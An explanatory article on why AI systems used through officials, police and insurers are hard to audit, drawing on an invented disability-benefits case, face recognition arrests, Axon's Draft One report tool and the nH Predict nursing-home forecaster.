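# Why undisclosed AI systems that act through people and companies are hard to audit

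## What does it mean for an AI system to act through people, out of public view?

Many AI systems never deal directly with the people they affect. A system scores a file, ranks a list or drafts a recommendation, and a person or an organisation then acts on it. For example, an official signs a letter, a company turns down an applicant or a worker runs an errand. Often nobody outside the organisation knows that an AI system was involved, so it is hard for outsiders to check whether the system works, whom it harms and who should be held responsible for it.

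In an invented case, a woman applies to a public agency for a disability allowance. Six weeks later she receives a refusal, signed by an official, on the grounds that her medical evidence does not support the level of need she described. She does not know that a recommendation to refuse was already on the screen when the official opened her file. The official spent four minutes on the file and agreed with the recommendation, which came from a software vendor's product built on a language model that the vendor rents from a larger AI company.

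The official and the agency are both *intermediaries*, people or organisations through which an AI system's output takes effect. The agency is also the *deployer*, the organisation that uses the system in its own work. The vendor and the larger company whose model the tool is built on are both *developers*, organisations that build AI systems or models (the European Union's AI Act uses the word "provider"). *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) reserves "deployer" for whoever operates a system and serves it to users, which would mean the vendor here if the vendor hosts the tool.

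Whether the agency has hidden anything is a separate question. *Secrecy* means deliberately withholding the fact that a system is in use, or how it works. It would be secrecy if a manager told officials to leave the tool out of their letters. A system has a *low profile* if outsiders don't know about it but nobody tried to keep it from them. That would be the case if the letter template was older than the tool, no rule required anyone to update it, and no claimant ever asked. The woman with the letter cannot tell whether the system is secret or just has a low profile.

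An *audit* is a check of a system's behaviour and effects against a stated standard by someone who does not run the system. Birhane, Steed and colleagues (2024) define it similarly in *AI auditing*, as an independent assessment of an identified target against articulated expectations, with the aim of accountability. *Compliant But Unsatisfactory* (2026), a paper on audits of software that analyses DNA evidence, relies on their definition and warns of "audit washing", in which a poor audit lends credibility to an inadequate system.

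Researchers use the term "external" auditor differently. Birhane and colleagues apply it only to an auditor that has no contract with the organisation it examines. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) uses "external" for an independent party that the organisation hires, and "third-party" for one that it does not. Whether an auditor is hired matters for hidden systems, because a hired auditor examines what the client chooses to show, while an auditor without a contract has to find the system first.

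### Four arrangements

The refusal combines two arrangements that can also occur separately. In the first, a person decides based on a system's advice, as the official did, and only a human's name appears on the decision, even if the agency wrote the software itself. In the second, a company or agency runs a vendor's tool, so a contract stands between outsiders and the system, whether or not someone looks at each result.

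AI developers also use models in their own operations, including models they have not released. This is called *internal deployment*, and the developer itself is the intermediary. The model writes code or runs experiments, and the results reach the outside world as the company's work. Chan and colleagues count such use as deployment. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) argues that audits should cover it because a model can cause harm even if the public never uses it. The paper focuses on *frontier models*, the most capable general-purpose models of their time.

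In the remaining arrangement, the roles are reversed. An *AI agent*, a system that carries out multi-step tasks using tools and little step-by-step instruction, hires a person to do something it cannot do, such as collecting a parcel or inspecting a flat. The worker who receives the instruction may not know that the client is a machine, whereas the official at the agency could at least see that the recommendation came from software.

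### What an auditor must establish

Suppose a disability charity notices that refusals have risen and wants to know why. It must establish five things, roughly in this order:

1. that a system exists;
2. who runs it;
3. what it produced;
4. what the person did with that output;
5. who can compel the records.

A gap at any point can stop the work.

If the charity has never heard of the tool, it will study the officials' training, guidance and caseloads. It might conclude that a new manager had made them strict, and nothing in that inquiry would lead it to the model. Birhane and colleagues put identifying the target in the first stage of an audit, before choosing a standard, measuring and reporting, so a system that nobody has heard of never gets audited.

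*Deep Secrecy* (Pozen, 2010) develops the sociologist Kim Lane Scheppele's distinction between shallow and deep secrets. A secret is shallow when outsiders know that someone is withholding something from them, and deep when they do not know there is anything to ask about. Only people who know that a secret exists can decide whether to search, complain or sue over it. Scheppele's secrets are intentional, but a low-profile system leaves the charity just as helpless even if nobody intended that. Pozen treats depth as a matter of degree and observes that hardly any secret is deep when described generally enough. People know that public agencies use software, for example, but that is little help to someone who needs to know that a particular model recommended a particular refusal.

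Suppose the charity then learns from a conference slide that the agency "uses AI in assessments". It still needs to find out which system that is and whom to ask about it. The agency may hold the licence while the vendor runs the servers, and a request to the wrong one gets no information. The charity also can't rely on testing a similar product from the open market, because the agency's version may have its own thresholds and instructions.

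Once the charity knows the vendor, it still needs the recommendation in the woman's file and in a few thousand others, along with the version of the model that produced each one. Running the tool again is not enough if the vendor has updated it since. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate audit finding can become misleading within days or weeks as the model, the surrounding software and users' behaviour change.

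An auditor also has to examine the official's part in the decisions. A *decision record* stores what the system recommended, what the person saw and what the person decided. From a set of these records, an auditor can calculate the *override rate*, the share of cases in which people depart from the recommendation. If officials overrule the tool in 2 cases out of 100, its errors probably become the agency's errors, although a rate that low would also fit a tool that is nearly always right. If they overrule it in 40 out of 100, the officials themselves may have caused the rise in refusals.

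Testing the model alone cannot distinguish between these explanations. In *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link*, Davis, Martin and Moon (2026) borrow a rule from aviation that evidence must come from the same level as the fault, so a failure of the whole system requires a test of the whole system. AI evaluations seldom do this. They cite a count in which more than 57 percent of measures for responsible AI target the model and 3 percent target the full system.

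Someone must also be able to make the agency and the vendor hand over the records. A court can do this during *discovery*, the stage of a lawsuit when it can order one side to give documents to the other, and a regulator may have powers of inspection. The charity has neither power, and Birhane and colleagues report that auditors with no formal connection to their target typically struggle to get the information they need. The charity could therefore know the outline of everything that happened and still be unable to prove any of it. The power to compel comes last because a demand for records usually has to name the records and their holder, but a regulator with the authority to make an agency list every system it uses could begin by using that power.

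### Many hands

Suppose the charity gets all the information and finds the cause. The agency's scanner dropped the second page of long medical reports, so the model treated the missing page as missing evidence and recommended refusal. The official read only the summary that came with the recommendation. The charity would still have to work out who was responsible.

In *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980), the political theorist Dennis Thompson described the *problem of many hands*, in which so many officials contribute to a decision, in so many ways, that it is hard to hold any of them morally responsible for it. Helen Nissenbaum applied the idea to computing in 1996, and *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, including Nissenbaum, 2022) applies it to machine learning. The problem arises at four levels, all of them present in the refusal. Nobody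 at the vendor made every development decision. Separate teams wrote separate parts of the product, on top of another company's model. The product depends on the agency's case-management software. The scanner, a piece of hardware, also contributed to the result. Cooper and colleagues add that machine learning makes the problem recursive, since a ready-trained model is itself the product of many hands.

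A person is ordinarily responsible for an outcome they helped to cause, unless they acted under compulsion or in ignorance. In the invented case, the official did not know about the missing page, the vendor did not know about the scanner, and the agency's technicians did not know how the model handles a gap, so each could plead ignorance. One alternative is to blame the agency as a whole. Thompson (2014), in *Responsibility for Failures of Government*, accepts legal and financial sanctions against organisations but objects to stopping there, because blaming only the organisation either blames every member equally or excuses them all.

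Thompson's alternative starts by describing the failure more narrowly. An unfair refusal has no single author, but one person may well be responsible for failing to compare the scanned files with the originals before the tool was switched on. Ignorance is also a weak excuse for some faults, because they are common enough that a competent official should expect them. An independent investigation separates individual mistakes from defects in the organisation's design. The organisation then names particular people to oversee that design, so that it is clear who is to blame if they neglect the duty.

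Even in a fully public system, so many people can be involved that it is hard to tell who is responsible. If the system is hidden, an outsider cannot even list the participants, so Thompson's investigation cannot begin. AI agents spread the work among even more parties, and *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) notes that the firms supplying the tools an agent uses often fall outside the AI Act's main categories.

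### The accountability horizon

*Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains* (Cobbe, Veale and Singh, 2023) adopts a definition of accountability as a relationship in which an actor gives an account of its conduct to a forum, such as a regulator, that can impose consequences. To do this, the actor must know what it is accounting for. The paper uses the term *accountability horizon* for the point in a supply chain beyond which an actor cannot see. A company generally knows whom it deals with directly, and perhaps whom those parties deal with, but no one beyond that.

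The claimant sees only the agency, while the agency sees the vendor and may know which model the vendor rents. The larger AI company sees a paying customer and a stream of requests, and has no particular reason to know that disability allowances depend on those requests. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) restates the idea that actors have limited visibility beyond their contractual partners.

One example is the system prompt, the standing instructions that a company places ahead of a user's text. Each organisation in the chain can add its own but, as *Position is Power* (2025) points out, can see only its own. The AI company might instruct its model to be cautious about medical claims while the vendor instructs it to keep summaries short, and neither would know how the two instructions combine in the text that reaches the official. Predictions also become harder to explain. *AI Supply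 Chains* (2025) considers a downstream developer who must explain each prediction but cannot probe the upstream model, and so has to build an explanation from those the suppliers provide. The result becomes less accurate as it passes along the chain.

All of this can happen without anyone concealing anything. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) gives three reasons why the organisation that answers to a regulator may be unaware of a risk. A supplier may know of the risk and keep quiet, most likely for commercial reasons; the supplier may not know; or the risk may appear only when components from different suppliers interact. The dropped page is an example of the third, because the scanner's maker and the model's developer could each have published everything they knew without revealing the problem.

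Even an agency that cooperates fully can therefore tell an auditor only about the parts of the chain it knows. Cobbe and colleagues conclude that in many cases no actor knows enough about both how a system was made and how it is used to assess the risks reliably, which is a problem for laws that rely on risk assessment. The chain can also change from one run to the next as data takes different routes. *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* (2026) therefore calls for audits that cover both the components and the relationships between them. Suppliers could learn a little more by checking who their customers are and what they intend, but Cobbe and colleagues expect this to reveal only another step or two of the chain.

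### Hidden systems that work well

Even if the scanner works and the tool makes fewer mistakes than officials did without it, keeping the tool hidden is still a risk. The claim that it works well comes from the people who run it, and applies only to the version they tested. The vendor may change the product, or the AI company may change the underlying model, and nobody outside could notice if accuracy fell. Good average accuracy also doesn't help a person whose case the tool gets wrong. She will appeal by sending more evidence of her need, because the letter listed that as missing, when she needed to challenge how the software read the evidence she had already sent.

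Another argument concerns legitimacy, the property that gives a public procedure its rightful authority. In *The Threat of Algocracy*, Danaher separates a concern about hiddenness, the covert collection and use of people's data, from a concern about opacity, people's inability to follow a system's reasoning. Danaher bases the argument about legitimacy on opacity, but part of it also applies to hidden systems. Danaher prefers a mixed view, which judges a procedure by its process as well as its results. Someone who looked only at results would find little wrong with a hidden tool that gets the answers right. But a process can also give the people it affects a chance to understand it and take part, so on the mixed view the claimant has lost something even if the refusal was correct.

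The agency did not necessarily do wrong. Lee, in *Bok*, quotes the philosopher Sissela Bok, who presumes that lies are wrong but makes no such presumption about secrets. Scheppele is stricter and presumes that deep secrets are unjust unless the keeper has compelling reasons. Pozen, though, sees no necessary link between how deep a secret is and whether its keeper acted properly. A low-profile system has no keeper whose conduct could be judged.

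An agency may also have sound reasons to withhold how a tool works. Dishonest applicants could use a published scoring rule to work out what to write, and the records that an auditor needs contain other people's medical histories. Brundage and colleagues, who want far more outside scrutiny of AI companies, accept that many details relevant to safety and security are legitimately confidential. These reasons apply much more to a system's contents than to the fact that it is used. Pozen argues that governments can disclose that a secret exists without revealing its contents, and the agency could have done so with one line in the letter telling the woman that software had assessed her file.

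## How does a human decision-maker hide the machine's part?

The claimant's letter carried an official's name and did not mention software. An organisation can produce such a letter easily and without anyone lying. A system produces a lead, a score or a draft, and a person adopts it, sometimes after a careful check and sometimes after none. The person then writes up the decision on the organisation's usual form, which has space for an official's name and reasons but not for the tool used. The system's output is missing from the case file, either because nobody saved it or because it is stored in a separate log.

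Without the system's output, even a reader who suspects that a machine was involved cannot compare what it proposed with what the person decided. Two well-documented cases come from American police work, where defence lawyers can read many of the files and have a strong reason to look for gaps.

### Face recognition as a "lead"

An officer searching for a suspect uploads a picture, often a still from a security camera. Face recognition software compares it with a database of mugshots, driving-licence photos or images copied from the web, and returns a list of people who look similar. Scientists don't agree on what counts as a match, so products differ in how many faces they return and how closely those faces resemble the picture. The officer then picks a candidate from the list to investigate.

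For the Washington Post's *Police seldom disclose use of facial recognition despite false arrests* (2024), reporters asked more than 100 police departments for records of facial recognition searches. Thirty supplied arrest reports and warrants, which covered more than 1,000 investigations over four years. The reporters checked court records for mentions of the software and contacted defendants or their lawyers where they could. The vast majority of those they reached did not know police had used it. The sample was not random, because the reporters approached only departments that had publicly acknowledged using the technology, and most of those did not supply the reports. Departments that have never acknowledged using it may well be less open.

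Officers who used face recognition often wrote that they had identified a suspect "through investigative means", or credited a witness or a colleague. Police in Evansville, Indiana, attributed one identification to a man's tattooed arms, long hair and earlier booking photos. A Louisiana detective swore in an affidavit that "a credible source" had suggested looking at Quran Reid, who lived in Atlanta, when the source was a face recognition search. Reid spent six days in jail over stolen credit cards in Louisiana, where he said he had never been, and learned from his lawyer that police had used the software.

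Some of this is deliberate secrecy. In Coral Springs, Florida, the police department attaches the message "Please do not document this investigative lead" to each search result. Its deputy chief told the Washington Post that state law exempts investigative techniques from public disclosure, and that the department would reveal the source if someone asked in a criminal proceeding. The police in Pflugerville, Texas, said their protocol does not call for listing every tool and database in a report, which is closer to keeping a low profile. Defendants are equally uninformed in both towns, and the Coral Springs offer only helps those who already suspect something. Criminal Legal News' *Digital Parallel Construction* takes its title from an older police practice, in which officers rebuild a case from a second source so that the first never has to appear in court.

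Miami's police had kept detailed logs since 2020, so the reporters could compare searches with court files there. The department ran 2,500 searches in investigations that led to at least 186 arrests and more than 50 convictions. Only about 1 in 16 of the people arrested, roughly a dozen, were told about the software. The department replied that officers had sometimes used it for purposes other than identifying suspects, such as finding a known suspect's social media accounts, but did not say how often. The 1 in 16 figure covers arrests involving any use of the software, so the proportion told among the people it identified is unknown.

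The county's chief prosecutor said that police had not told her office about the technology in the vast majority of cases, so prosecutors could not tell the defence about it. After seeing the findings, police and prosecutors promised clearer disclosure, but the prosecutor's office would not commit to reviewing the 186 cases.

### Why a lead can matter as much as evidence

Police who do not disclose a search usually argue that it only gives them a name, and that other evidence, which the defence gets to see, must justify the arrest. This argument is fair when the later evidence is independent of the search, but that evidence often depends on it.

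In April 2025 a man in Jacksonville, Florida, bought a car that turned out to be stolen. Investigators ran footage of the seller through face recognition, which flagged Jalil Richardson as an 85 percent match. Richardson lived 400 miles away, and his time cards showed he was at work during the sale. He spent 86 days in custody. According to Reason's *He Spent Over 80 Days in Jail After Florida Cops Arrested Him* (2026), the only other investigative technique anyone identified was a photo line-up, which police showed to the witness and the witness's brother. The sheriff's office disputes that face recognition was the deciding factor.

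A line-up is a weak check on a face recognition match, as the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) explained in a lawsuit over another arrest that began with a search by the same sheriff's office. The software picks people who look like the culprit, so even a wrongly matched person will resemble the culprit. Police then add photos of "fillers", innocent people chosen because they resemble the suspect. The suspect may be the only person in the line-up chosen for resembling the culprit, so a witness who picks the closest face will tend to pick the software's candidate. The resulting file contains an eyewitness identification that looks like entirely human evidence.

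An officer's own comparison has the same weakness. Kimberlee Williams, who lives in Oklahoma, spent six months in jail in 2021 over bank withdrawals in Maryland, a state she had never visited. Someone on a mailing list of police and private investigators had run the suspect's picture through face recognition and sent back her name. According to Davis Vanguard's *Woman Wrongly Jailed for Six Months Over Facial Recognition Error* (2026), which draws on an ACLU report, the detective who applied for the warrant claimed to have confirmed the match by comparing two photos. A large enough database will often contain a stranger who looks like the suspect, and the search picks people out by resemblance, so checking the resemblance again adds very little.

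Police have arrested at least 15 people since 2019 because of bad matches, according to an ACLU count reported by Reason. That count can include only cases in which somebody found out about the software. If the Miami figures are at all typical, most people arrested this way would never have known to complain.

### What courts and legislatures now require

American prosecutors must hand over evidence that favours the accused if it is material to the case, a rule known as *Brady* after a 1963 Supreme Court decision. Courts disagree about whether it covers face recognition. *In New Jersey, Fair Trials Demand Facial Recognition Disclosure* (Lesley, 2026) describes the conviction of Willie Lynch in Florida. Police did not disclose that they had identified Lynch with software, or that the software gave the match only one star for confidence. An appeals court found no violation in 2018, because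 Lynch had not shown a reasonable probability that the material would have changed the result. Lesley also cites *People v. Clark*, a 2025 Michigan appeal, as an example of courts refusing as "too speculative" a request to learn whether police had used face recognition at all. Under such a ruling, a defendant must already have evidence that police used face recognition before the court will order them to disclose it.

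New Jersey has gone furthest toward requiring disclosure. In 2023 an appeals court there ruled that Francisco Arteaga, who was accused of robbery, was entitled to 13 items of information about the facial recognition search that had identified him. The New York Police Department, which had run the search, refused to supply them, and New Jersey prosecutors reduced the charges. By then Arteaga had spent four years in jail awaiting trial. He maintains his innocence but pleaded guilty, and told the Washington Post that he took the plea to get back to his children.

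The New Jersey Supreme Court returned to the subject in *State v. Tybear Miles* (2026). After a fatal shooting in Jersey City, an informant who had not seen the shooting recognised a man in footage recorded nearby as "Fat Daddy" and gave police an Instagram name. An officer put the profile photo through a face recognition system and reported a "positive match" for Miles. The defence later received the results of what appeared to be two searches. One put images of Miles in the first five places, and the other ranked him eighth out of ten.

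Prosecutors argued that the search was merely an "investigatory tool" that they would not mention at trial, and that the informant's tip would have led to Miles anyway. The court unanimously rejected these arguments for withholding the basic facts, because the defence could use those facts to question the later identifications and the quality of the investigation, or to point to someone else on the list. The state must therefore identify the software, its version, the database and the operator, and supply published error rates, the photo that police searched with, any edited copies and the matches. The court declined to apply the Arteaga list to every case, but expected this basic information to be the minimum for a fair trial in most. Source code stays protected unless the defendant shows a particular need for it.

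Even a court order cannot recover a record that nobody kept. The New Jersey State Police searched its system and found no record of a request under Miles's name or case number. The public defender's office said it was "very unclear" where the results in the file had come from.

Other disputes concern what police tell a judge before an arrest or a search. In Cleveland, officers applying for a warrant to search Qeyeon Tolbert's home wrote that a regional intelligence centre had identified him. They left out that the centre had used face recognition and that only two of the eight photos it returned showed Tolbert. The trial judge threw out the evidence from the search, including a handgun. ACLU of Ohio's *State v. Tolbert (amicus)* (2025) records that an appeals court reversed the decision in September 2025 because the judge had not determined whether any false statement in the application was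 intentional or reckless.

A federal judge in Kentucky was firmer in November 2026, ruling that the US Constitution forbids an arrest based only on an uncorroborated conclusion by AI, as ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) reports. A detective there had matched footage of a man with a suspect cheque to an old mugshot of Alain Vizcay Osorio, who lived in Nebraska. In the signed complaint, the detective credited "investigative tools" for the photo and said that it matched the video, according to Diario Judicial's *Que el algoritmo no te mande en cana*. Osorio spent 15 days in custody before getting bail, and prosecutors dropped the charges once he showed that he had been at work in Nebraska. His claim for damages can now go ahead, but no court has yet decided whether his allegations are true.

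State laws in Maryland, Montana and Washington also require police to tell defendants about face recognition before trial, according to Reason's *New Jersey Supreme Court Requires Transparency for Facial Recognition Evidence* (2026). Colorado passed a disclosure law in 2022, and police in Arvada gave the Washington Post documents showing that they had disclosed every use since then. In Austin and San Francisco, which had banned police use of the software outright, officers got around the bans by asking neighbouring forces to run the searches, which put another intermediary between the software and the case. Austin has since outlawed the practice.

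### Draft One and the vanishing draft

A face recognition search leaves a list of candidates, if anyone saves it. Draft One, a product of the police equipment company Axon, was designed to leave less behind. It uses a variant of ChatGPT to draft a written report from the audio, but not the video, recorded by an officer's body camera. The draft contains bracketed gaps for the officer to fill in or delete. The officer edits the text, signs an acknowledgement that AI generated it, and copies it into the department's records system. The draft disappears when the officer closes the window.

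In July 2025 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, published an investigation based on user manuals and police records it had requested. The group found no stored record of which words came from the software and which from the officer. An Axon product manager had said at a public discussion that this was "by design", because the company did not want to create "more disclosure headaches" for its customers and prosecutors. The missing draft is therefore a clear case of secrecy about how a system works, even where a department openly says it uses the product.

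Another Axon representative replied that an officer using a word processor does not have to save every draft either. That comparison is reasonable for the officer's own edits, but not for the first draft, because every version of an ordinary report comes from the person who was there. EFF argues that Draft One involves two parties and should produce separate records of the text Axon's system delivered and the text the officer submitted. If a finished report describes a "threatening gesture", for example, a defence lawyer will want to know whether the officer saw one or the software inferred it from the sound.

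Axon's logs show when an officer requested a draft and signed the acknowledgement, but EFF found no function that lists every report written with the tool, so an auditor may have to open the officers' logs one at a time. The police in Lafayette, Indiana, told EFF that they could not produce a list. The sheriff's office in Palm Beach County, Florida, requires a sentence at the bottom of each such report saying that AI helped to write it, so it could find more than 3,000 reports from about four months with a keyword search. The disclosure is meant for people reading a single report, but it also lets auditors find the reports in bulk. When a Colorado department struggled to answer a journalist's request, Axon wrote that it tracked the reports internally, and exported the data.

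California has since required police to disclose when AI helped write a report. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 524 on 10 October 2025 (GovBuddy, *SB 524*, 2025), and it took effect on 1 January 2026 (AW Attorneys, *SB 524*). The enacted text (AGORA, *California SB 524*) requires every police agency to adopt a policy on reports written fully or partly by AI. Such a report must name the program and state prominently: "This report was written either fully or in part using artificial intelligence." The officer must sign to confirm that the facts are correct. The agency must keep the first draft for as long as it keeps the report, along with a record of who used the AI and which footage it processed. The law defines the first draft as the text produced solely by AI, so an officer cannot file an edited version as the original.

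Comparing the first draft with the final report shows what the officer changed but not why, and the officer may have checked an untouched draft closely and found it accurate. The law does not require agencies to record the model version, keep intermediate drafts or publish anything, so a defendant still has to obtain the first draft through discovery. It also covers only reports generated from camera recordings or an officer's dictation. Utah's SB 180, passed the same year, requires a disclaimer and a certificate of accuracy but, according to EFF, no stored draft. In December 2025, EFF still described Draft One as erasing the first version.

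### Agreement is not influence

Suppose the benefits agency in the invented case had kept all its records. Its tool assesses 1,000 claims (these figures are also invented) and recommends refusing 300 and paying 700. Officials refuse 290 of the 300 and pay 690 of the 700. They have followed the tool in 980 cases, an agreement rate of 98 percent and an override rate of 2 percent.

A low override rate could mean that officials never opened a medical report, or that they read every page and reached the tool's answer themselves. The same doubt applies to health insurers whose staff use forecasts from tools such as nH Predict to decide on care. Auditors lack evidence of how the same people would have decided without the advice.

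The agency can find out by experiment. It randomly divides the next 1,000 claims into two groups of 500. The tool assesses all of them, but officials see its recommendations for only one group. They refuse 100 claims without the advice (20 percent) and 150 with it (30 percent). Because the division was random, the best estimate of the advice's influence is the difference, 10 percentage points, with a 95 percent confidence interval of about 5 to 15 points.

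That is a net figure. Advice can also lead an official to pay a claim that he or she would otherwise have refused. To see both effects, the auditor splits each group by what the tool recommended. One breakdown that fits the totals is this:

| | Advice shown | Advice withheld |
|---|---|---|
| Tool recommended refusal | 145 of 150 refused | 85 of 150 refused |
| Tool recommended payment | 5 of 350 refused | 15 of 350 refused |
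| All claims | 150 of 500 refused | 100 of 500 refused |

Officials who saw the advice agreed with it in 490 cases out of 500, the same 98 percent as before. Officials who did not see it reached the tool's answer in 420 cases, or 84 percent. Most of the agreement was therefore independent of the advice, but the advice still increased the number of refusals by half. Among the claims that the tool recommended refusing, the advice raised the refusal rate from 57 to 97 percent.

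The experiment does not show whether the 50 extra refusals were mistakes. The tool might have identified ineligible claims that tired officials missed. To find out, the agency would need reviewers to reassess the claims from the original evidence without knowing which group each came from. The experiment may also underestimate the tool's influence if officials have used it for years and learned to judge claims as it does, because they would still judge them that way when its advice is hidden.

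Each step needs its own records. To calculate the agreement rate, an auditor needs the tool's recommendation and the final decision for every claim, including those that were paid. The experiment also requires the random assignments, a log of what appeared on each official's screen, and the recommendations that the tool made but nobody saw. The review of mistakes needs the claimants' evidence as they submitted it, and appeal results would help. Every entry should state which version of the tool was used. An agency that starts keeping these records only after a complaint will have none for the decisions in dispute.

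### How far people defer

Researchers can measure deference more directly by deliberately giving people wrong advice. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues had 27 radiologists grade 50 breast X-rays with suggestions from what the radiologists thought was an AI system. In the main set of 40 images, 12 of the suggestions were wrong. The least experienced radiologists graded about 80 percent of images correctly when the suggestion was right and about 20 percent when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists were less swayed, but their accuracy still fell from 82 to 46 percent.

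*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) reviews several reasons for such results. People accept a system's suggestions even when the suggestions are wrong, and they are more likely to agree with a suggestion they see before forming their own view. People who must approve one request after another stop paying close attention. The paper argues from earlier research, reports no new experiment, and mainly concerns software that acts in many steps. Its point about when people see a suggestion still points to a simple safeguard for the benefits agency. Officials could enter a provisional decision before the recommendation appears, and the system could store both. An auditor would then see every decision that changed after the recommendation appeared, although officials who know that advice is coming may put less effort into their first answer.

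Police work provides rougher evidence. Jason Killinger was leaving a casino in Reno, Nevada, in 2023 when its face recognition system matched him to a man whom the casino had banned for falling asleep there. Killinger was carrying several identity documents, including a driving licence with his photo and a different name from the banned man's. Biometric Update's *Lawsuit alleges systemic misuse of facial recognition by Reno police* reports that the officer arrested him anyway, suspecting a conspiracy involving the state's licensing department. A former guard at the casino later swore that up to half of the alerts on his shifts were false, while its security director put the rate at about 10 percent. The officer had strong evidence against the match and explained it away, though one arrest cannot show how common such deference is.

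That mistake also nearly went unrecorded. A detective watched footage of the banned man, saw that he was not the man who had been arrested, and concluded that the arrest was wrongful. Court records show she was ordered not to write a report on that conclusion, according to Biometric Update's *Reno PD liability in facial recognition arrest lawsuit comes down to training*.

### Who takes the blame, and what honesty costs

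At a deposition in January 2026, the Reno officer took full responsibility for the arrest. He had also testified that he may have made hundreds of similar arrests under department policy, and his supervisor had told him by phone to go ahead with this one. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this position a *moral crumple zone*. Her paper *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) compares the human operator of an automated system to the part of a car that buckles in a crash to protect the driver. The operator protects the technological system by taking the blame, despite perhaps having had little control over what the system did. Elish developed the idea from accidents such as the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant.

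Elish's idea fits the Reno case only in part. The officer could have believed the driving licence, so he had more control than Elish's typical operator. An official with four minutes per file and only a summary to read has less control. A signature looks the same in both situations, and some legal duties depend on whether a person was involved at all.

A person can also shift blame onto the machine. EFF warns that an officer whose testimony contradicts an AI-written report could say that the software wrote the false passage and that he failed to edit it properly. That would make a possible lie look like carelessness. Without the software's first draft, a court cannot easily tell whether an officer is blaming the software for his own false statement or taking the blame for one the software wrote.

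Hiding the machine can also protect a person's reputation. In *The Transparency Dilemma*, Schilke and Reimann (2025) report 13 experiments in which participants judged people and organisations, such as professors, analysts and investment funds, that had or had not disclosed using AI. Participants consistently placed less trust in those who disclosed it, and trust fell further when a third party exposed the use. Somebody who cares only about being trusted will therefore weigh the certain loss from disclosing against the larger loss they would suffer if exposed. If exposure reduces trust twice as much as disclosure does, staying silent loses less trust on average whenever the chance of exposure is below one half. Compulsory disclosure, as in California, takes that choice away from the officer, but Schilke and Reimann found that disclosure reduced trust even when it was mandatory.

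## How do companies and contracts keep an AI system out of reach?

Officials who have to disclose a tool can disclose only what they know about it. The vendor knows how it works, another company may own the vendor, and contracts limit what all three may tell outsiders. Patients or employees who try to trace a decision back to software therefore face legal and commercial barriers as well as missing paperwork. Several of these barriers appear in the dispute over nH Predict, a tool that forecasts how long elderly Americans will stay in a nursing home.

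### Layers of companies

Medicare, the US public health insurance programme for older and disabled people, pays private insurers to cover members who choose a "Medicare Advantage" plan. Several of these insurers hire a contractor, naviHealth, to manage members' care after a hospital stay. Casey Ross and Bob Herman of the health news outlet STAT described naviHealth's tool in a 2023 investigation, reprinted on the Pulitzer Prizes' *Finalist* page. A case manager enters the patient's diagnosis, age, living situation and abilities, such as how much help he needs to get to the toilet. The software finds similar people in a database of 6 million past patients to estimate how many days he will stay and when he will go home. According to UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026), it also predicts how much the patient will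 recover, how much therapy and help he will need, and his risk of returning to hospital.

The forecast reflects how long similar patients stayed, which may differ from how long they needed to stay. Ziad Obermeyer, who studies algorithmic bias at the University of California, Berkeley, told STAT that some patients leave nursing homes because they cannot pay or have poor insurance, and that the software learns from those departures too.

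In 2019, Frances Walter, an 85-year-old in Wisconsin with a shattered shoulder, got an estimate of 16.6 days. Her insurer, Security Health Plan, stopped paying on the 17th day, when she still could not dress herself or use a walker without help. Two days before the denial, a naviHealth doctor had cited the estimate to argue that she no longer qualified. More than a year later, a federal judge called Security Health Plan's decision "at best, speculative" and ruled that the insurer owed her for more than three weeks of treatment.

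Walter's insurer had not built the tool, and the company that had, naviHealth, changed owners three times. Cardinal Health bought it in 2015, a private equity firm in 2018, and UnitedHealth, the largest Medicare Advantage insurer, in 2020 for $2.5 billion. Tom Scully, who founded naviHealth, told STAT, "I have no idea what United's doing." UnitedHealth put the company under its Optum division and renamed it Home & Community Care in 2024, according to Becker's (*Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case*).

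Layers of companies and contracts mainly block the patient, who may ask or sue the wrong company. When families sued UnitedHealth over nH Predict, they named the parent company, the insurer and naviHealth, and left room for 50 more defendants whose names they did not know. The companies still reserved the right to argue that the families had "sued the wrong party", according to the *Joint Status Report* (2025). A denial notice that named the contractor and any forecasting tool would cheaply remove much of this difficulty.

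### The 1 percent target

UnitedHealth Group says nH Predict does not decide anything. About 2,000 care coordinators, mostly nurses and therapists, work with patients and may approve care but not deny it. If they cannot establish that care is necessary, they refer the case to one of about 122 medical directors, who are doctors. The company says only these doctors deny coverage, and that they apply Medicare's criteria without relying on the tool.

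Ross and Herman obtained internal documents showing that in 2022 naviHealth set coordinators a target of keeping nursing home stays within 3 percent of the days the tool predicted. In 2023 it narrowed the target to less than 1 percent. The target applied to a coordinator's patients as a group. If the tool predicted 100 days in total for ten patients, their stays had to total less than 101 days. A coordinator could therefore give one patient extra days if another left early, but could not correct a tool that predicted too short a stay for nearly everyone and still meet the target.

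Former employees told STAT that supervisors watched these figures closely and that missing the target could lead to discipline or dismissal. One of them, Amber Lynch, said naviHealth fired her for missing performance goals, including this target, and for late paperwork. The company replied that the target was one of several measures, that missing it only led supervisors to look for reasons, and that nobody applied it to an individual patient's care. It also said it was false that it rewards staff for using a tool to deny care.

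The tool can influence which patients are denied even if a doctor signs every denial. The coordinators run the software, assemble the medical records and decide whether to press for more care. UnitedHealth also says that coordinators use nH Predict to help set the dates when they review a patient's stay and may refer the case to a doctor, so a shorter forecast can lead to an earlier review. The documents and the company's denial can't show how many patients would have stayed longer without the tool. Finding that out would require comparing similar cases with and without the forecast.

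### "That's proprietary"

Amanda Ford, who arranges rehabilitation for patients at a Massachusetts hospital, told STAT that when hospital staff asked insurers to explain denials, the answer was "That's proprietary." Christine Huberty, a lawyer who represents Medicare patients for free, said she often found the tool's report only after filing a legal complaint. NaviHealth said it routinely shares the findings with doctors and patients, though not the report itself. The company had published no study of how well the tool performs in practice.

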